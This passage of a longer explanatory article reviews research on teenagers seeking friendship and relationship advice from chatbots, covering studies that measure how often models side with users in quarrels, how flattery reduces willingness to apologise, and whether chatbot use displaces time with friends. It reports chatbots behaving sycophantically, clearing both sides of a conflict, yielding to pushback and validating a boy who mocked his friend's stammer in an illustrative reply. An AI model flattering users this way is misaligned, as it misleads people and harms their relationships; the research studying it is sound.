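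The effects also differ from one teenager to another. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* describes a finding that, in pairs of best friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, support was associated with a relative increase in symptoms. By contrast, *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports that co-rumination, which means repeatedly discussing problems with a friend, can protect socially anxious young teenagers from depressive symptoms to some extent.

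Some talk among friends is harmful to other people. Arizona State University's *Bawdy talk among adolescents can begin a cascade* (2018) describes research in which teenagers talked with friends on camera at 16 and 17. Those whose conversations included sexually coercive language were more likely to have committed sexual coercion by their early twenties. Ha sees a similar danger in a chatbot that backs up a controlling boyfriend.

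A chatbot should fairly be compared with friends like these as well as with wise ones. One clear advantage is that a chatbot can't become depressed from hearing about a teenager's problems. Malamut and Andrews cite evidence that co-rumination can increase a best friend's symptoms too. But a friend gets bored, changes the subject or goes to bed, while a chatbot will usually keep answering as long as the teenager keeps typing, so it could make dwelling on a problem easier. Friends who dwell on a problem together at least tend to become closer.

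### Left out of a friend's plans

A 15-year-old girl might see on Instagram that her best friend went to the cinema with two other girls and never mentioned it. The researcher Alison Lee described a similar case on the March panel, according to the Center for the Developing Adolescent. A high-school student's group chat went quiet because her friends had started another one without her, and then she saw a picture of them together captioned "real ones only". She told Lee that she didn't know how to begin making up after an argument.

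The 15-year-old has six things to do, and a chatbot could affect each of them differently.

| Step | How a chatbot could help | How it could do the step for her | How it could let her skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming down | Ask her to put the feeling into words | Soothe her every time she is upset | Distract her until she forgets why she was upset |
| Interpreting the friend's motive | Suggest innocent explanations as well as hurtful ones | Give a verdict on the friend | Agree that the friend was cruel before she has wondered why |
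| Deciding whether to speak | Ask what she wants from a conversation | Tell her to speak or to let it go | Make her feel well enough to drop the matter without deciding |
| Speaking | Rehearse with her | Write the message for her to send | Be the only one she tells |
| Hearing the reply | Prepare her for an answer she won't like | It can't, since only the friend knows her reasons | Play the friend in a role-play that she treats as the real answer |
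| Repairing the friendship | Suggest an apology or a plan to meet | Write the apology | Keep her company while the friendship fades |

Help with calming down seems the least worrying. Lee's team collected about 1,500 descriptions of what young people asked AI when they wanted help with emotions or relationships. Many used it to vent, and some said they felt clearer afterwards or better prepared to talk to the people in their lives. These are their own impressions, and Lee didn't report whether they went on to have those conversations.

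Asking a chatbot to interpret the motive is riskier, because it has only the girl's side of the story and chatbots tend to favour their users. A mutual friend might know that someone's mother had bought only three tickets. Lee also found that young people often ask AI to interpret romantic signals, such as whether eye contact means that a girl likes them. She wondered whether this would help them read such signals in person or weaken their ability to do so.

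If the chatbot writes the message, the girl loses practice at finding her own words, but she still has to send it and deal with the reply. She loses more if she confides only in the chatbot. Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old who built a relationship-advice app and also spoke in the published discussion, said that opening up to an AI doesn't teach a teenager to open up to a person. A person might think differently of the girl afterwards, and she has to learn to take that risk.

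The friend's reply is the most important step for learning because it can show the girl that she misjudged the friend's motive. The friend may have thought the girl was away that weekend, or may really be tired of her, which is painful but worth knowing. Without a reply, the girl can't correct any mistake about the motive and may carry it into the next quarrel.

### Advice before the conversation, or instead of it

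Suppose the chatbot sensibly advises the girl to raise the matter calmly. If she does so the next day, she still speaks, hears the reply and has a chance to repair things, and the advice may help her do all three better. She does none of this if the advice makes her feel understood and she never raises the matter.

Asking a chatbot for advice before talking to friends could still harm a teenager's learning if she came to need it every time. A girl who asks it to interpret every silence and draft every text would get little practice in judging people for herself, even if her friends replied often.

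It is sometimes reasonable to skip the conversation. One trip to the cinema may not deserve a serious talk, and knowing when to let something go is also a skill. A girl who is afraid of a controlling boyfriend may be safer if she talks to her mother first instead of confronting him alone.

How much she loses also depends on what she would have done without a chatbot. She might have told another friend. *Revealing the self in a digital world*, a review of research on how teenagers confide in each other, concludes that doing so builds trust and strengthens friendships, so she would have missed out on some closeness with that friend, even if the two of them would only have rehashed the problem. She might have asked her best friend directly, in which case she has lost the practice that the Arizona State researchers care about. Or she might have sulked for a week and said nothing, in which case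 the chatbot didn't replace a conversation.

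## What does a chatbot say when a user describes a quarrel?

Chatbots often tell people that they were right in a quarrel when most outsiders would say they were wrong. Some chatbots do this about twice as often as others. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when an honest answer would not. The Arizona State researchers' worry about unrealistic expectations depends on this sycophancy, because a chatbot that disagreed as often as a friend does would be unlikely to teach a teenager to expect constant agreement.

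### Judging other people's quarrels

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts in which voters had blamed the writer. On average, the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases.

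One writer asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

The 51% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the researchers used only posts whose writers the voters had blamed. Any disagreement with the voters therefore counted as siding with the user, and a model answering at random would have scored about 50%. The researchers' test on 3,027 general requests for advice doesn't have this problem. People endorsed what the advice-seeker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often.

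Another way to separate flattery from poor judgement is to tell a chatbot the same story from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts. One version came from the person the voters had cleared, and the other described the same events from the viewpoint of the person at fault. A chatbot that clears both narrators is fitting its verdict to whoever is asking.

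In the first version of one pair, a 15-year-old was angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the second, the mother asked about going out for a "much-needed night" with colleagues. The chatbot told both they weren't at fault.

Klem and Peters collected the answers in April and May 2026 through both consumer apps and the companies' interfaces for software developers. The table shows how often each model cleared both people of blame.

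| Model | In the app | Through the developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

If each verdict were a coin toss, both people would be cleared in 25% of pairs, so in the apps three of the four models favoured the narrator more than chance would explain. But clearing both people may be fair in some of these cases, since a teenager can reasonably be annoyed about dinner while the mother is entitled to an evening out. The chatbots couldn't point this out because they had to answer with a single label and no explanation.

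Most sycophancy research tests models through the developers' interface rather than the app a teenager would use. For three of the four models in the table, this would have understated how sycophantic the app is. For DeepSeek, it would have overstated it, so no simple correction works for older results.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

The tendency to agree comes largely from training, and no one has to program it deliberately. After a language model has learned to produce fluent text, its makers ask people to compare answers to the same question. They then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. If people prefer answers that say they are right, the model learns to give more of those answers.

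According to a summary by Choi, Hao and colleagues in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people frequently preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones that corrected them. Models trained on those people's choices showed the same pattern.

Users also seem to like agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. A company that judges its product by satisfaction or repeat visits therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

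Users' demand for agreement probably has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, and people found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Companies may already be close to the amount of agreement that users like best.

A chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel. If a boy leaves out that he shouted first, the advice he gets won't take it into account. An honest human adviser would be misled too, but could at least say that the other person might tell it differently.

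Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the company's chatbot, found that users pushed back on its advice in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. Anthropic suggests that pushback and a one-sided account make it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral.

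Choi and colleagues found a similar drift even when the follow-up message contained no real argument. They gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships and followed each reply with a question such as "Are you sure?". In the second reply, the models were more likely to accept the user's account of the situation and to support the user's moral position. Support for the user's moral position increased much less with Gemini.

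These results are harder to interpret than verdicts on quarrels. Many of the prompts describe a worry, such as feeling jealous despite a partner's constant reassurance, and may give a chatbot little to challenge. The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which leaves little room for the other person's point of view.

### What agreement does to the person who asked

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of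 it.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (roughly 25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour was about half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where belief in being right rose by 1.5 to 2 points and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1 to 1.5 points. People are probably harder to sway about a quarrel they have actually lived through.

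The researchers also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the study didn't track whether people made up.

People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. They rated its competence and integrity about 6% to 9% higher, and in the live experiment they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Teenagers expect friends to be loyal, so agreement from a chatbot that seems objective could persuade them more than agreement from a friend.

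The effect may have arisen partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Ha believes that seeing another person's view is one of the skills teenagers need to practise, and a reply that never raises it doesn't prompt them to try.

The experiments have two important gaps, the first of which is the participants' age. They were 38 on average, and the paper doesn't mention any minors. Teenagers might be more easily swayed because they have less experience of quarrels to check the advice against, or less easily swayed if they are used to chatbots and discount the praise.

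The other gap is the lack of a neutral comparison, since everyone received either approval or criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The groups could therefore differ because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, because the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. A teenager who would otherwise have asked nobody might have been just as stubborn without the chatbot.

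### Compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who received no advice, but they studied economic choices, not quarrels. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with another person. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be especially sycophantic.

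The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. People who used the especially sycophantic chatbot ended up about as far apart as those who received no advice. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected AI advice to drive people further apart.

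The researchers think people learned something useful from the chatbot and made allowances for its flattery. That is encouraging, but the same may not be true when a user describes a quarrel. A chatbot can draw on a lot of information about investing, but it can't determine why a particular friend stopped replying. It could still help by suggesting explanations the user hadn't considered instead of agreeing that the friend is selfish.

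### Has sycophancy fallen?

Anthropic reports that its own models have become less sycophantic. In a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, it identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Of these, 12% were about relationships. An automated grader found sycophancy in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all the conversations in which people sought guidance. In some of the sycophantic relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

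Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways users push back, and used them to train newer models. To test the result, it gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

This is a real improvement on a difficult test, but it doesn't mean that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also graded the test with one of its own models, and it acknowledges that other changes between the versions may have contributed to the improvement.

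Evidence from across the industry is less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the choice the user was leaning towards than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. The messages concerned economic decisions, so the test wouldn't detect a fall limited to relationship advice.

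Some simpler forms of sycophancy have almost disappeared from recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found none in 22 of 24 results on basic tests, such as whether a model takes back a correct answer when the user objects. But in a sample of ten requests for advice, one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user in 80% of its replies when told to reason in the standard way, compared with 30% for people. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but it shows that a model can pass the basic tests and still flatter someone who asks for advice.

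The 51% found by Cheng and colleagues is how often models approved of someone the voters had blamed, while the 21% to 45% found by Klem and Peters is how often models cleared both sides. Because the two studies measured different things, the lower figures don't show a decline. Measuring a trend would require testing each new model on the same quarrels with the same scoring, preferably in the app.

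### Tests with teenage users

Most tests that simulate teenage users have looked at how chatbots handle dangerous situations rather than ordinary quarrels. In Stanford's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan describes how researchers posing as teenagers easily got companions on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika to talk about sex, self-harm and violence. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes another team's tests of 25 chatbots, which used invented teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. A chatbot could respond well in all these tests and still take the teenager's side in every quarrel.

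*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 276 short dialogues in which a risk emerges gradually. Family conflict was one of seven kinds of risk. The study used ten invented teenage profiles that differed in age, personality and family background. On average, 17.1% of the models' replies were harmful, and adding a safety system cut this to 5.3%. But the 17.1% covers all seven risks, including body image and pressure at school, and none of them is about falling out with a friend or partner. Many of the models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were also old by 2026.

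*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) covers more of the relevant situations, including controlling relationships, manipulation by peers and conflict between family and school. A test like this could show whether a chatbot backs up a controlling boyfriend, as Ha fears it might. It would be more informative if it also included the girlfriend's account of the same events.

For *I am here for you* (2025), researchers showed teenagers imaginary conversations between a student and two chatbots and asked which style they liked. In one conversation, a project group had ignored all of the student's ideas, and the chatbot sympathised and said it was proud of the student. This more personal style appealed to adolescents, especially the socially and emotionally vulnerable. But liking a sympathetic reply doesn't mean being misled by it, and the student hadn't obviously done anything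 wrong.

### Experts and friends

Supportive answers can be useful even when they are too kind. A girl who is furious with her father may need to calm down before she can talk to him. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* (Sharma, Vohra and Vowels, 2026) reviewed 130 studies and concluded that chatbots can help people settle their emotions, reflect and rehearse skills, but that unconditional validation gets in the way of lasting personal growth.

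The review describes research in which users rated AI answers about relationships as more empathic and more helpful than answers from human experts. Chatbots can therefore make people feel understood, which matters if a teenager would otherwise tell nobody. But higher ratings don't show that the advice was better, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to apologise.

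According to the same review, qualified relationship therapists gave single chatbot sessions high marks for empathy, active listening and exploring the problem. Their ratings are harder to dismiss because the therapists weren't the ones being flattered. But a single session can't show whether a chatbot would challenge someone who brought it the same complaint every night for a month.

The comparison with Reddit may make chatbots look worse than a comparison with a teenager's friends would, because friends take sides too. Reddit voters are strangers with no reason to spare the writer's feelings, whereas a best friend might well say that the other girl was awful. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The sycophantic reply had much the same effect on their judgement either way, so a flattering friend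 could do similar harm.

A friend may know more about a quarrel between two girls than a chatbot does. She also has her own reason to want them to make up if she has to sit between them at lunch the next day.

### A validating answer and a useful one

A chatbot can disagree with someone without being cold. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people pairs of replies telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong. Each pair contained an original reply and a version rewritten to engage more with the user's perspective. Rewriting raised the ratings of human comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but those of chatbot replies by only 0.13 points, perhaps because the chatbot replies were already polite. Participants also thought users would be more likely to listen to the rewritten versions.

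Several common sycophancy scores rose when the researchers made a reply more considerate, even though it still told the user they were wrong. Some reports of very high sycophancy may therefore reflect politeness. The double verdicts in Klem and Peters' test avoid this problem because they depend only on whom the chatbot blames.

However, telling a model to be more considerate can make it give in to the user more. Isley and colleagues got better results by having the model form its own judgement first and then express it considerately.

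Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot that his best friend has ignored him for three days. At lunch the boy had joked about his friend's stammer, and everyone laughed. He asks whether his friend is overreacting.

A chatbot that validates the user might reply, "That sounds really hurtful. You were only joking, and a good friend would tell you what's wrong instead of shutting you out. You deserve people who get your sense of humour."

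A more useful reply might be: "Three days of silence from your best friend must be miserable. I don't think he's overreacting, though. You joked about something he can't help, in front of other people. I've only heard your side, so there may be more to it. Could you tell him you're sorry about the joke and ask how he's feeling?"

Both answers start with sympathy. In the first, the chatbot then treats the friend's silence as the offence and gives the boy no reason to speak to his friend. In the second, it asks him to think about how the joke felt to his friend and leaves the conversation to the two of them. The boy may like the second answer less, and he could stop reading at its second sentence.

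He could also object that his friend jokes about the stammer all the time and laughed along with everyone else. The chatbot would have good reason to soften its answer if this new information is true, but not if he only repeats that it was a joke. It can't check which details he has left out, but someone who was at the table could.

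## Do teenagers talk to chatbots instead of people?

Some teenagers talk to chatbots instead of people, at least occasionally, but researchers haven't established that chatbots make teenagers in general talk to people less. Surveys keep finding that young people who confide in chatbots are lonelier and more distressed than those who don't. Most of these surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first. The studies that followed people over time mostly involved adults, and their results conflict.

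### Three explanations for the same link

One explanation is relational displacement, in which a teenager who takes her troubles to a chatbot talks less to her friends and gradually loses touch with them. Another is selection, in which teenagers who are already lonely turn to chatbots because they have fewer people to talk to. Both could happen at once. A lonely girl might start confiding in a chatbot, see even less of her friends, and then rely on the chatbot more.

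Selection alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between users and non-users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely ones confide in a chatbot, compared with 15% of the rest. That makes 80 lonely users and 120 who aren't lonely, so 40% of users are lonely. Among the 800 non-users, 120 are lonely, which is only 15%. Loneliness would be more than twice as common among users, even though the chatbot hadn't made anyone lonely.

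Surveying the same teenagers again a year later would help distinguish between the two explanations. Of the 800 who weren't lonely at the start, 120 confided in a chatbot and 680 didn't. If selection is the only explanation, about the same share of each group should have become lonely, say 10%, or 12 of the 120 and 68 of the 680. If chatbots displace friends, a larger share of the chatbot users should have become lonely, perhaps 24 of the 120, or 20%.

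Researchers can also run the comparison in reverse, by checking whether teenagers who didn't use chatbots at first were more likely to start using them if they were lonely.

| Explanation | Does chatbot use predict later isolation? | Does isolation predict later chatbot use? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |
| Both at once | Yes | Yes |

Even a "yes" in the displacement row wouldn't prove that chatbots displace people. A boy who changes schools might download an AI companion in the first week and lose touch with his old friends by Christmas. He started using the chatbot before he became isolated, but the move caused both. Researchers can adjust for events like this if they asked about them, but they rarely ask about everything that matters.

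### What the school surveys found

In Ontario, 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships with friends, family or others, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Of these students, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. The students who had asked a chatbot also felt lonelier and were less sure that they mattered to other people.

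The question matches the Arizona State warning more closely than most questions do because it mentions relationships, although it groups them with feelings of every kind. Many respondents were not yet teenagers. The average age was about 13, according to The White Hatter, a Canadian site about online safety.

The percentages also imply that about 35% of students with serious emotional problems had used a chatbot in this way, compared with about 14% of students without such problems. This comparison sounds as if students with problems turn to chatbots, while the original one sounds more as if chatbots cause the problems, but both describe the same students. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, said the results don't mean that AI is causing these struggles, and that using it this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human support.

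Serious problems were about twice as common among the students who confided in AI. The gap shrank to 26% once the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, how much students felt they mattered and how much they used AI for schoolwork. If 30% of students who didn't confide in AI had serious problems, about 38% of otherwise similar students who did confide in it would have them.

That drop is consistent with both selection and displacement. Much of the original gap reflected users' greater loneliness, which may have led them to chatbots in the first place. But if confiding in a chatbot made students lonely, and the loneliness then made them distressed, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm the chatbot had done.

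The Jed Foundation (2026), an American non-profit that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 middle- and high-school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly a third used AI for advice about relationships or solving problems, more than one in ten talked to it for companionship, and nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Students who used AI in these ways tended to be lonelier and in poorer mental health, and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

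The foundation's published figures for advice and companionship show how many students used AI for these purposes, but not whether they talked to people less as a result. The foundation nevertheless introduced the figures by saying that some students use AI in ways that "replace human interaction or support".

Its later release, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2026), put the most alarming finding in the headline. The foundation's July summary had described this as a greater "history" of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among these students. A history can go back years, so some of them may well have had suicidal thoughts before they used a chatbot. The link is still a good reason for a parent or teacher to pay attention when a student confides in a chatbot.

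The schools in the survey weren't a random sample either, because they all belonged to the foundation's own programmes. Schools may join these because they are worried about their students' mental health. This matters more for the share of students who use AI when they are sad than for the link with loneliness, which would probably appear in other schools too.

### Teenagers with nobody to tell

Another survey, by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, suggests that some young people turn to AI because they already lack someone to talk to. It covered more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. Of the 12% who had used AI for their mental health, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI this way if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they hadn't known that professional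 help was possible.

If these young people are right that they had no trusted friend, the chatbot didn't replace conversations with one, though it may have made them less likely to look for one. A boy with nobody to talk to has a strong reason to risk telling a teacher or a cousin something personal, but that reason may weaken if a chatbot comforts him every evening. Laura Erickson-Schroth, the foundation's chief medical officer, seems to have meant something similar when she said in *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* that AI tools often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to support from adults.

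The same research found that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI was a substitute for care than when it was part of wider support. This could mean that substitution is bad for people, but it could also mean that young people without other support start out in worse situations, which a chatbot can't do much about.

### Choosing a chatbot over a person

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers, 33% of the 758 who used AI companions said they had discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a person. That is about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed, including those who had done it only once or twice. CBS News reported the 33% as a share of all teenagers, but the slides in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* show that only companion users answered the question.

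Roughly a quarter of American teenagers reported having at least one serious conversation with a chatbot that they could, in principle, have had with someone they knew. This is the most direct evidence in any of the surveys that chatbots replace conversations with people. But a girl who told a chatbot that she was being bullied could truthfully report such a conversation even if she told her mother a week later.

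In the same survey, however, 80% of companion users spent more time with their friends than with AI companions. Common Sense Media took this to mean that teenagers put human friendships first.

The 80% figure concerns time and the 33% figure concerns particular conversations, so both can be true. Someone can spend every lunch break with friends and tell only a chatbot that her parents are separating. The Arizona State researchers worry mainly about conversations like that one, so the 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. But teenagers who spend hours with friends will still have plenty of small disagreements to practise on, even if they also confide in a chatbot.

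### What young people type into chatbots

Survey answers depend on memory and honesty. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Anne Maheux and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps on their own phones and tablets. The data came from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices, and covered only families who had switched on the app's keyboard. A language model sorted the text into themes, and people reviewed its work.

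The researchers counted "app-days", meaning one user's activity on one AI app on one day. On 62% of app-days, the young person used the AI as a tool, for example to get information or complete a task. Violent content and sexual role-play each appeared on 15% of app-days, romantic role-play on 8% and friend-like conversation on 6%. An app-day could have several themes, and violence often occurred alongside sexual or romantic role-play. Younger users were more likely than older ones to have violent, sexual or romantic conversations.

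These are shares of app-days rather than of young people, so someone who chats every day is counted many times. A few frequent users could account for most of the friend-like conversations.

Use was very uneven. Half of the young people used an AI app on four days or fewer during the study, and on a typical app-day they sent about six messages. One used AI on 247 days, and the highest count for a single app-day was 2,865 messages. Sending six messages a day on four days takes little time that could have gone to friends. If chatbots are replacing much contact with people, this is probably happening among a small group of heavy users, and an average across all teenagers could easily miss it.

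The study probably understates how common personal use is. Young people who know that a parent's app is recording their typing may take private matters to another device. The researchers also left out apps whose chatbot is secondary to their main purpose, so the data wouldn't include conversations with the companions inside social media apps.

Maheux and colleagues also didn't test whether chatbots displace conversation with people. They didn't measure loneliness or well-being, or examine how much the young people talked to friends. They call for research that combines records of AI use with psychological measures. Maheux's work with middle-school students, which NPR has described, is a separate project. A later study could use the same method to count how much teenagers type to their friends in the months before and after they start using a chatbot. That would come much closer to measuring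 displacement than asking them how lonely they feel.

### Teenagers who couldn't stop

Researchers at Drexel University analysed 318 Reddit posts in which people who said they were 13 to 17 described relying too much on Character.AI. The university's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that about a quarter of the posts suggested the writer used the app for emotional or psychological support, such as coping with loneliness. Some writers said their use had disrupted their sleep, caused trouble at school or strained their relationships.

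The researchers compared the posts with six recognised components of behavioural addiction and found examples of all six. These included growing emotionally attached to the chatbots in place of people, feeling sad or anxious without the app, needing more of it to feel satisfied, and quitting only to return days or weeks later. Many writers said their use began as something helpful or harmless and later became hard to stop.

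The study covers only teenagers who chose to post about their chatbot use, and only their posts about overreliance. A teenager who used Character.AI for a month and got bored had little reason to post. Because every post in the sample describes a problem, the study can't show how common such problems are.

The order of events the writers describe, from casual use to attachment to trouble with people, is more interesting. But they told the story after deciding that the app was to blame, and some may have had troubled relationships before they downloaded it. They also took their worry about chatbots to other people, even if those people were strangers on Reddit, so they hadn't given up on human advice altogether.

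### Following teenagers over time

Studies that measure the same teenagers repeatedly could do more to separate displacement from selection, but the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls such evidence "especially limited". It describes one study of Chinese adolescents. Those who were more anxious or depressed at first tended to become more dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI didn't predict worse mental health later.

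This result matches the selection row of the table. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because it concerns dependence rather than ordinary use, and anxiety rather than isolation. A boy could talk to his friends less without becoming depressed, at least for a while. But it is the only result here that compares the two directions in teenagers, and it doesn't support the idea that AI use came first.

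### Following adults over time

There is more evidence on adults, but it applies only indirectly to teenagers. Adults have usually had years to make friends and learn to keep them, so a chatbot may affect them less. They can also live alone and go days without seeing anyone, which few teenagers in school can do.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in Psychological Science, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It measured isolation in two ways, and the results differed between them.

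One measure was a single question about emotional isolation. People whose use of chatbots for company increased tended to become lonelier on this measure, which fits displacement. The other measure was a broader set of questions about social connection, which gave steadier results over time. People who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more, which fits selection, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later.

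The researchers read the two results together as initial evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots and that this may make them lonelier over time (the third row of the table). This is plausible, because the single question might detect a change in mood that a slow-moving measure of someone's whole social life would miss. But a bad week can also more easily affect the answer to a single question, and testing several measures raises the odds of finding a link by chance. The researchers described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution about drawing strong conclusions.

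*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* also concerns how people felt, not how often they saw anyone. Someone can feel lonelier while seeing their friends as often as before, perhaps because a chatbot's endless attention makes the friends seem distant. That would be harmful, but it wouldn't mean the chatbot had displaced time with friends.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The paper concludes that heavy users were worse off largely because chatbot use displaced time with people.

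I think this conclusion goes further than the data. The study measured time spent with people in person only in the second survey, so the link between that time and chatbot use comes from one point in time, as in the school surveys. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had never seen many.

The links were also weak. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use was only 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. The resulting difference in well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to notice in daily life. Heavier use at the first survey didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use.

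Nearly 63% of participants also didn't complete the second survey, often because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but adjustment can't show what happened to the people who dropped out.

The study is more convincing on how habits develop. People who used Character.AI heavily at first were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, including those who had come for other reasons. The teenagers on Reddit described a similar pattern. But continued use isn't inevitable. About a quarter of those who completed the second survey had stopped using the app by then.

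### Experiments with adults

A randomised experiment can rule out selection because it assigns people to groups by chance, so lonely people end up in every group in roughly equal numbers.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the best-known experiment on chatbots and loneliness, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Nearly 1,000 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

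In a randomised experiment, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomised the type of conversation, not the amount, so this doesn't prove that chatbots replaced time with people, although news coverage can make it sound that way. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a short daily minimum, so, as in a survey, the lonelier ones may have used it more.

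The randomised part gave milder results. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything they liked, but they also tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

Two other experiments did compare chatbot users with people who weren't talking to one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

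The other study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, compared friendly chats with AI to writing a journal. It found no significant difference in loneliness, social connectedness or the quality of people's social interactions. People didn't become more dependent on AI either.

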